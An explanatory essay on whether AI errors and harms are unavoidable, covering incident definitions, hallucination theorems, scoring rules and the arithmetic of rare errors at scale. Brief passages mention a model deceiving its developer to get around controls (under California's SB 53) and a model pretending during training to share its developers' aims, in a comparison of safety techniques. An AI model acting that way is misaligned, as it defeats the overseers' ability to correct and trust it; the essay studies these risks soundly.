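# Are AI mistakes and harms unavoidable? The arguments, the evidence and what they mean for safety planning

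## What is claimed when AI harm is called unavoidable

Many people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to make mistakes and cause harm whatever precautions anyone takes. They expect this of chatbots, medical software and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. This expectation matters for safety planning because a hospital or government that regards some failures as certain will spend its money differently from one that hopes to prevent them all. It is hard to assess because people use words such as "unavoidable" and "inevitable" for several claims that differ in strength and rest on different evidence.

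In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told two partners of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*). He added that the same had happened with earlier technologies and that society would develop "some guardrails". He gave no evidence beyond this precedent and did not say how severe the harm would be, when it would happen or how it would come about.

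In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Tegan Maharaj (2025), a researcher at the Quebec institute Mila with a background in ecology, went further. She said that in 2016 she might have thought it possible to guarantee that no AI disaster would ever happen, but she no longer believes it. "We basically expect these disasters to happen," she said, and she listed AI-free zones, working human backups, off switches, warning systems, drills and quarantine protocols as ways to prepare. The organiser's summary of the talk calls the disasters "inevitable", a word Maharaj did not use.

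Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, made a weaker claim in February 2026. According to The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he thought a "Hindenburg moment" for AI was "very plausible". He meant a disaster that would destroy confidence in the technology, as happened with airships after the hydrogen-filled Hindenburg burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Someone can find such a disaster very plausible and still believe it will never happen. Wooldridge blamed commercial pressure for the release of products with too little testing, which implies that more testing would lower the risk.

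In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and had Maharaj on its steering committee, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise readers to expect some incidents and some wider social harm from the most capable AI systems "even when safeguards are in place". They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The two statements are compatible because expecting some incidents does not imply that any particular incident was unavoidable.

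### Error, harm, incident, accident and catastrophe

An *error* is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong by the standard for its task. *Harm* is damage to people, property, rights or institutions. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, and it suggests 50 milligrams for a patient who needs 5. The system has made an error, but if the pharmacist notices the extra zero and corrects the order, the error causes no harm.

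Harm can also occur without an error. A system that writes a convincing scam email for a fraudster has done what its user asked, though it may have broken its developer's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, and an *accident* is an incident that caused unintended harm. If the pharmacist stops the wrong dose just before it reaches the patient, the hospital has had an incident that safety engineers would call a near miss. If a nurse gives the 50 milligrams and the patient falls ill, the hospital has had an accident. An intruder who altered the software to poison someone would have caused an incident but not an accident. A *catastrophe*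 is harm on a very large scale, and is sometimes irreversible. The same fault would approach a catastrophe if it reached many thousands of patients across a country before anyone traced it.

At every stage, something can stop a dosing error or limit the harm it does. The software can reject any dose above the drug's known maximum. The pharmacist can check the order against the patient's chart. A nurse can spot the first symptoms, and a doctor may have an antidote. If the hospital reports the case promptly, the manufacturer can withdraw the faulty version. If the manufacturer released it to only three hospitals at first, few patients will have been exposed. Any of these safeguards may fail, but nearly all of them have to fail before the fault can injure thousands. Anyone who claims that harm on that scale is unavoidable must therefore show that the safeguards will fail, as well as that the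 system will make mistakes.

Organisations that record AI failures draw these distinctions differently. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts any alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" only for actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards". The error the pharmacist caught could enter the database if someone reported it publicly, but it would not be an incident under the OECD's definition.

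*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares laws and finds that they differ as well. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents" in which harm has occurred, and it sets a 10-day deadline for reporting a death. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers one kind of event that need not have hurt anybody, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

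Harms are also difficult to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one model's failure, spread over many people, is one incident or many. Depending on the answer, the year's record for the faulty dosing software shows one incident or thousands, so a "rate" of AI harm means little until its author defines the unit.

There is also no agreed figure for when a serious accident becomes a catastrophe. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but legislators dropped it from the final text. Perset and Aranda define an "AI disaster" without a number, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. On that definition, preparation can affect whether a disaster occurs. The same dosing fault might overwhelm a region with one understaffed hospital but remain a serious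 incident in a region with ten. The OECD's article *Name it to tame it* adds reversibility as a separate dimension of harm, which is useful because the size of a harm does not determine whether it can be undone. A large financial loss can be repaid, for example, unlike the death of a single patient.

### Four grounds for expecting harm

Some people base the claim on theorems showing that any system that meets stated conditions must make certain errors. Such a result is mathematically certain, but it applies only to errors as the theorem defines them, and those errors may not hurt anyone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that a mathematical guarantee of safety may rest on a formal definition too narrow to exclude some catastrophes. The same caution applies to proofs of impossibility.

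Others point to how much AI is used. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. With that much use, even a very rare error will turn up somewhere. This argument requires only an error rate above zero and a great many uses, not a theorem about AI. It shows that errors will occur, but harm also depends on how often people catch them and how much damage the uncaught ones do.

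Another argument is based on the structure of complex systems. According to normal accident theory, operators should expect accidents wherever the parts of a system affect one another in unforeseen ways and failures spread faster than anyone can intervene. These accidents come from how the parts are arranged, and can happen even when every part works as its designer intended. Maharaj takes a related approach, modeling AI risk as ecologists model ecosystems, and recommends redundant measures at several scales, from the individual to the country.

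The remaining ground for calling harm unavoidable is that people could prevent it but will not make the sacrifices required. Wooldridge's remark about commercial pressure is an argument of this kind, as is Maharaj's doubt about off switches. She thinks organisations without a human backup will have too strong an economic reason to leave the AI running. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. Their example is a rule against building AI more capable than the systems of 2010. The rule would work if everyone obeyed it, since those systems could not cause a catastrophe. Dung and Mai reject it as a serious proposal because the benefits of stronger systems are so large that many developers would build them anyway.

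The last ground differs in kind from the other three because it is a forecast of what people will choose, and people respond to laws, prices and rivals. Casper and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. Those incidents were avoidable, but the people who could have prevented them did not. An engineer who thinks that harm *cannot* be prevented and a regulator who thinks that companies *will not* prevent it may make the same prediction for next year, but only the regulator has a reason to change the incentives.

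Altman's argument from earlier technologies fits none of the four neatly. Past technologies caused harm for a mixture of reasons, and their history does not show which of those reasons will apply to AI.

### Four claims about what is unavoidable

The word "unavoidable" can attach to at least four different things. The dosing software shows how far apart they are.

| What is said to be unavoidable | In the hospital example | What would prove it wrong |
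|---|---|---|
| Some error | The software will at some point suggest a wrong dose | Software that never errs at this task |
| Some serious harm | A wrong dose will at some point injure or kill a patient | Barriers that stop every dangerous dose, or a decision to stop using the software |
| A fixed rate of harm | The share of patients injured will stay the same whatever the hospital does | Any measure that lowers the share |
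| A catastrophe | One fault will injure patients on a very large scale | A reliable limit on how far one fault can spread |

The claim that some error is unavoidable is the easiest to defend, and hardly anyone disputes it for a system in wide use. Theorems and the large number of uses both support it directly. The claim that serious harm is unavoidable needs more support, because the error must matter and must get past the people and devices meant to catch it. Altman's "really bad stuff" and the expectation in the Singapore document are both claims about serious harm.

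The claim that the rate of harm is fixed is much stronger, and Altman, Maharaj and Wooldridge did not make it. None of the four grounds establishes it either. If people refuse to pay for prevention, the rate may stay where it is, but only until they change their minds. The claim is easy to confuse with a true one about total harm. Suppose the software injures one patient in 10,000 and doctors use it for a million patients, so that 100 are injured. If engineers then cut the rate to one in 100,000 while use grows to 50 million patients, 500 are injured. The rate has fallen tenfold, but injuries have risen fivefold, and someone who sees only the number of injuries might well conclude that safety work achieves nothing.

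Evidence about ordinary errors is only weak evidence about catastrophe. A thousand separate wrong doses in a thousand hospitals are small accidents, with different causes and different chances to intervene. A catastrophe requires connected failures or a single enormous one. Maharaj expects "disasters", but she doesn't say how severe an event must be to count as one, so a listener could take her to mean anything from a regional power cut to something far worse.

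Each of these claims also needs to specify a time period and an amount of use. For example, it may be nearly certain that the software will injure someone if a national health service uses it for ten years, but quite unlikely if one clinic uses it for a week.

### From "no system is perfect" to "plan for failure"

Most people who call AI harm unavoidable do so on the way to practical advice. They seldom write out the whole argument, which runs roughly as follows:

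1. No system that people build is perfect, so every AI system will sometimes err.
2. Every safeguard against those errors will sometimes fail.
3. People will go on using AI systems very widely, including in places where errors can do serious damage.
4. Some errors will therefore get past the safeguards and cause serious harm.
5. People who have prepared for a failure can limit the damage better than people who have not.
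6. Developers, users and governments should therefore plan for failure as well as try to prevent it.

The first two premises are safe enough generalisations from experience. Dung and Mai note that every safety technique depends on something fallible, such as the people who write the code or the machines that run it. Premise 3 predicts what people will do, and those who want to halt AI development are trying to make it false. Premise 5 is plausible, though Casper and colleagues point out that it is difficult to prepare for unknown kinds of incidents. The premise does not apply to a harm after which nobody is left to recover.

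Step 4 is the weakest step in the argument. It does not strictly follow from the first three premises, because an error has to coincide with a failure of the safeguards in a case where the damage is serious. With enough uses, that becomes very likely for many kinds of harm. How likely depends on the actual error rates and safeguards.

The advice in step 6 would still follow from a weaker version of step 4. A hospital has good reason to keep an emergency generator, even if a power cut is not inevitable, when a power cut is fairly likely and would be dangerous, and the generator costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Wooldridge's "very plausible" would justify preparation just as well as "inevitable", provided the expected benefit is worth the expense. People who argue for resilience (the ability to limit damage and recover after a failure) therefore gain little by overstating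 their case.

### Two steps that do not follow

Some versions of the argument wrongly infer from "every safeguard can fail" that "all the safeguards will fail together". Each safeguard fails under some condition, but there may be no single condition under which they all fail, and even if there is one, it may never arise.

Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show how much the risk of harm depends on whether safeguards fail independently. In their example, each of ten safeguards fails one time in ten, and harm occurs only when all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten safeguards always fail together, the probability is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

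Real systems lie somewhere between safeguards that fail independently and safeguards that always fail together, and even a small overlap can account for almost all the risk. Suppose a shared weakness defeats all ten safeguards at once in one case in a hundred, and they otherwise fail independently, with each safeguard's overall failure rate still one in ten. The probability of harm is then almost exactly one in a hundred, which is ten times lower than with a single safeguard and a hundred million times higher than with ten fully independent ones. It is therefore a mistake to infer that the safeguards will all fail together, or that ten layers must be safe.

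The premise that every technique can fail doesn't establish how much their weaknesses overlap, which is a question for research. In an analysis they call exploratory, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including one in which a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Two other techniques had largely complementary weaknesses: debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers read and alter a model's internal activity. On paper, almost none of the seven conditions would make both fail.

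The other faulty step is to infer "harm cannot be reduced" from "harm cannot be brought to zero". Even if some harm will always remain, the present rate may be well above that minimum. Suppose the dosing software makes 1,000 dangerous suggestions in a year and a hospital's pharmacists catch 90 per cent of them, letting 100 through. If they caught 99 per cent, 10 would still get through, but 90 fewer patients would receive a dangerous dose.

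The incidents that Casper and colleagues judge preventable with existing methods are evidence that present harm is above any unavoidable minimum, but they give no count, so how far above is unclear. Even if a harm can be reduced, it may not be possible to reduce it *enough*. Cutting fatal doses from one in ten thousand to one in ten million is plainly progress. But for a catastrophe that nobody could undo, the same thousandfold reduction might still leave a probability that few people would accept.

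## Proofs that some errors always remain

The most precise arguments that AI will always make mistakes are theorems about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large collections of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. Most of these theorems concern hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. They rest on different assumptions. Some prove only that a model will give wrong answers to contrived questions that nobody may ever ask, while others prove that it will get real people's birthdays wrong.

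### A world constructed to defeat every model on a list

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a proof that researchers and journalists have cited as showing a basic limit on language models. The paper avoids defining real-world truth by working in a "formal world", where a ground truth function, *f*, gives every possible question exactly one correct answer. It counts any computer program that eventually answers every question as a language model. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer to at least one question differs from the one given by *f*. This is broader than the usual meaning, because any mismatch counts, even "I don't know" in reply to a question whose correct answer is a date.

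The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, counting each stage of training as a separate model. Every current language model can go on such a list, because they all finish their computations within a known time limit. The proof then lists all possible questions and records each model's answer to each one in a table. Finally, it goes down the diagonal of the table, defining the correct answer to question 0 as different from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as different from model 1's, and so on without end.

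In the made-up example below, all the answers are whole numbers, and the truth is always one more than the number on the diagonal.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **1** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | **9** |
| Truth (*f*) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Model 2 answers question 0 correctly but gets question 2 wrong. In the same way, every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is.

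A second theorem shows that each model fails on infinitely many questions. This time, the correct answer to question n must differ from the answers of models 0 to n. Models 0 to 3 answered question 3 with 9, 3, 9 and 9, so the correct answer can be 10. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

Xu and colleagues take the models first and then construct a truth, *f*, that contradicts them, so they prove that for any model there is some possible world in which it errs. For a single finished model this is almost trivial, since anyone can pick a question, look at the model's answer and declare a different answer correct. Xu and colleagues do not prove that *f* resembles medicine, history or any other subject people ask about. They apply the theorem to real systems because, they argue, the formal world is part of the real one. But software that suggests drug doses has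 to match only the truth about drug doses, which nobody constructed to contradict it.

Mathematicians also know of sets of questions that no program can answer entirely correctly, even though the questions and their correct answers are fixed before the program is chosen. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running. Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that it follows from classical results of the 1930s that any program forced to answer yes or no to every such question must get some wrong, but a program that is allowed to decline to answer can avoid errors.

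### Infinitely many failures can still be rare

The theorem about infinitely many failures does not show that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws that conclusion from it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. Model 20 is wrong about question 20 and the infinitely many questions after it. If it answers the first 20 correctly, though, its error rate is only one half to the twentieth power, or about one in a million.

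Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal proof and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth on which every possible language model makes errors. They then prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the ground truth is. This result requires enough training data, acceptable answers throughout that data, and training questions drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. They conclude that problems with hallucinations in practice are due to the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument.

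Calculating in advance how much data is enough also requires a lower limit on the share of questions that are no longer than any given length. An operator might know, for example, that at least 99 per cent of questions have fewer than 500 characters. Without this information, more data will still reduce the error eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how much it will take. In practice, the information is easy to get. A company can measure the length of the questions it has already received, and commercial systems cap the length of their input, so 100 per cent of questions fall within the cap.

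The amount of data is a much bigger obstacle. The training method in the proof memorises the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. In the worst case, that data must include nearly every possible string up to the chosen length. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially with string length for any method that doesn't use some regularity in language. They do not propose the memoriser as a design, and they expect real models to need far less data because language does have regularities. Their result therefore shows that frequent errors don't follow from the diagonal proof, but it doesn't show that any practical system can reach a negligible error rate.

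### When new situations do not resemble the training data

The requirement that training questions match users' questions is also harder to meet than the length requirement. Bowen Xu (not the Xu of the diagonal proof) centres his argument on this difficulty in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). In what he calls a closed world, patterns in past data continue to hold, and more data can reduce errors to a low level. In an open world, a system meets situations and tasks its developers did not foresee. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the farmer kills it.

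He separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its own training data, which developers can in principle correct. In false generalisation, it extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern fails, which he considers inevitable. He argues that adding a second model to detect the first one's errors does not solve the problem, since the detector will also meet new cases. He also rejects "I don't know" as a reply to everything new, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2, and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, should be able to work out 1 × 2.

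Xu also rejects the diagonal proof, arguing that real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and a training set could in theory contain them all. Xu is right that the inputs are finite, but this would be little help to a developer, because there are too many strings of even 20 characters to include in a training set.

The open-world argument describes real use better than the diagonal proof does, but it is weaker as a proof. A pattern may continue even if nothing guarantees that it will. To conclude that errors are inevitable, one also has to assume that the world will keep producing cases that break the patterns a model has learned. This is very likely over years of wide use, since companies introduce new drugs and legislatures change laws. But the assumption is empirical, and it implies no particular error rate. Developers can also retrain a model after each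 error, which removes that error even if others remain.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical account that predicts which facts a model is likely to get wrong and roughly how often. They later published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their theorem shows that a base model will make errors even if the text it is trained on contains none. A base model is what developers have after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they fit the model to a large body of text. Further training turns it into an assistant.

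Kalai and colleagues compare producing a text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid, which they call "Is-It-Valid", or IIV. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each;
- err is the probability that the model produces a text from E;
- err_iiv is the share of mistakes the model makes on a test in which half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors, if it accepts a text as valid whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|;
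- δ measures poor calibration, as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. Each erroneous text has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but a model that accepts it produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. If a well-calibrated model rejects valid texts, all the texts it rejects, taken together, still get as much probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid texts among them can receive a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

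Suppose the training data contain nothing about one person's birthday and "I don't know" is not a possible answer. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It classifies every wrong date correctly but misclassifies the true one, so err_iiv is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same figure.

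Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be something new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which shrink as the data grow. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19.3 per cent with ten billion training examples, but only 7.7 per cent with a million.

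This minimum depends on how often the data repeat each fact, so it is not a fixed error rate for AI. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as the publication year of *The Shining*, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. The theory covers only arbitrary facts. The paper also cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination varied with the novelty of the training data, as the theory predicts.

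Other errors have other causes. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though the details of real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. A better model, DeepSeek-R1, avoided this error by reasoning step by step, spelling out the word and finding the single D.

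### Why abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample is a program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers the questions in the database, does well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because a program that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text is badly calibrated by this measure. Its δ can be large, and subtracting a large δ can bring the minimum error rate down to zero. Developers can train a base model to abstain in this way after pretraining, but this makes it less well calibrated.

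Abstention also reduces the number of questions a system answers. Imamura proves that, for a formal theory of arithmetic, no program that always returns a reply, even if that reply can be an abstention, can answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statement that the axioms settle. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura stresses that the result concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

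Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in their setting a model cannot avoid hallucination by giving up calibration unless it also stops producing statements that are absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true. Suppose there are a million unseen statements and at most 1,000 of them are true. Any new statement then has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being true, so a model that can say anything new has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of being able to say something false. Collecting more data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

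The result depends mostly on the second assumption. That assumption suits birthdays but not sums, because the rules of addition determine the answer to a sum the model has never seen. Das and Srivastava tested whether their result still holds when the assumptions fail. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews, and had people and larger language models judge whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts that were new closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. These models are far simpler than current chatbots, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucination while the model continues to say new things.

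Another line of theory studies what a program gains from being allowed to make mistakes. In a model by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, a program sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only valid new strings. It can do this for any countable collection of candidate languages, so errors eventually stop in this model. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the analysis to programs that keep making errors forever at a limited rate. These programs can handle some larger collections, and the higher the permitted rate, the more collections they can handle. This is again a trade-off between errors and coverage, though the setting is far removed from answering ordinary questions.

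### How scoring keeps errors alive

If models can abstain, something else must explain why assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one per cent chance of being right can only help. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

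If wrong answers are penalised, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only above a certain level of confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, answering therefore scores better on average only above 75 per cent confidence. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and at 60 per cent it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent with a penalty of 9.

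Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should include the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it. In the Nature version they tried this on four models released in 2025, with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71 to 61 per cent correct, although it also made fewer errors. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even when the question included the rule, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely say how much confidence they require.

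In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can improve decisions about when to answer. They kept the model Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. Compared with a filter based on the model's own estimate of whether it was right, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On a second set of questions, which the selector had not trained on, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains. Bowen Xu predicted this difficulty for detectors.

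Models already differ greatly in how often they decline to answer unanswerable questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species of microbe and allowed "NA" as an answer. The rate of false answers ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent across the models.

### From a proof about error to a conclusion about harm

None of these theorems measures damage. Kalai and colleagues count a wrong birthday and a fatal drug dose as one error each in their bound, and acknowledge that their framework does not separate errors by magnitude. Xu and colleagues likewise count every departure from *f* as an error, whether or not it does harm.

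A hospital can also choose a task to which the theorems hardly apply. It could restrict its dosing software to looking up standard doses in a table that pharmacists have checked and referring every other case to a person. This is a medical version of the database that Kalai and colleagues describe. Someone could still type a wrong number into the table, but that would be a human error, not a consequence of any theorem about learning. Abstention can also do harm. If the software suggests no dose at night and no pharmacist is on duty, a patient may go untreated even though the system has made no false statement.

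*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses the use of these models in finance, assumes that nobody can completely eliminate hallucinations and recommends managing the risk instead. The recommendation can be justified without that assumption, just as a hospital can justify an emergency generator without believing that a power cut is inevitable.

A proof that errors can become very rare does not settle whether those rare errors would cause harm either, because what counts as negligible may depend on the field, as Suzuki and colleagues accept.

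## Why rare errors become near-certain when AI is widely used

An error that is too rare for any single user to worry about can still be almost certain to happen to somebody. The reason is arithmetic that applies to anything people do many times, with or without AI. Let p be the chance of an error in one use, and suppose that the uses are independent, so that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another. The chance that one use goes right is 1 − p, the chance that two both go right is (1 − p)², and the chance that n all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

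1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number of errors, meaning the average over many batches of n uses, is np.

Suppose a hospital's dosing software suggests a wrong dose once in a million uses.

| Uses | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

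If an error occurs on average once in a million uses, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million uses will contain none, because other batches of a million contain two or more. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called the general principle that, with a large enough sample, "any outrageous thing is likely to happen" the law of truly large numbers (quoted in MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*).

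ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*. At that volume, an error that affected one prompt in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

In practice some prompts are much riskier than others. If the chances of error are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk. Suppose a million people each ask a different question, and the model is certain to get one wrong and all the others right. The average error rate is still one in a million, but an error is now certain, whereas it would be 63 per cent likely if every question carried the same risk. The error is also easier to prevent, since the developer has only one answer to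 correct. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous prompts.

### The error rate and the number of errors

The number of errors can rise while the dosing software gets safer, as with the injured patients in the earlier example. If engineers halve the error rate and use grows fourfold, the number of errors doubles. The number rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

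Someone deciding whether to rely on the software for a particular patient needs to know its error rate, but a health service also has to decide how many staff should investigate errors, and that depends on the total number of errors.

Press coverage of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reported both the error rate and the number of errors. The start-up Oumi tested the overviews on 4,326 factual questions for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85 per cent in October to 91 per cent in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model. The error rate fell by two-fifths, so use would have had to grow by two-thirds to keep the number of wrong answers the same. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) still estimated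 tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year.

These totals depend on uncertain assumptions. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year, but 9 per cent of five trillion searches is 450 billion, so his figure fits only if about half of all searches produce an overview. Both totals also assume that overviews err as often on ordinary searches as on Oumi's test questions. The Decoder reports that Google said the study had "serious holes". The study also did not compare the overviews with what users would have found in ordinary search results, so it does not show how many *extra* errors the overviews cause.

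The expected number of errors depends on how an error is defined as well as on how much a model is used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates this number by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the next adds any reply the model should have refused to give, and the broadest adds gibberish. The paper also finds that models with similar scores on ordinary safety tests can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures.

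Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality. They rated the potential as severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but wrote that such rates still mean "meaningful absolute numbers" at the current scale of use. In their sample, one in 1,000 would be 1,500 conversations. They mostly measured the potential for distortion, not whether anyone came to harm.

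An error rate can also fall faster than use grows. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports that it cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Use would have to grow almost threefold to cancel the smaller cut and fivefold to cancel the larger one. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third between February and December 2026, from 900 million to 1.2 billion. Total use grew by more than a third if each user also sent more prompts.

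### When errors arrive together

The formula for the chance of at least one error assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when millions of people rely on the same model. Suppose a country's hospitals use the dosing software a million times a day. If errors are independent and occur once in a million uses, the hospitals get about one wrong dose a day. Suppose instead that the software is perfect except on one day in 10,000, when a shared fault makes 1 per cent of its suggestions wrong. The hospitals then get 10,000 wrong doses in that one day. The long-run average is still one wrong dose a day, but the average gap between failures is about 27 years.

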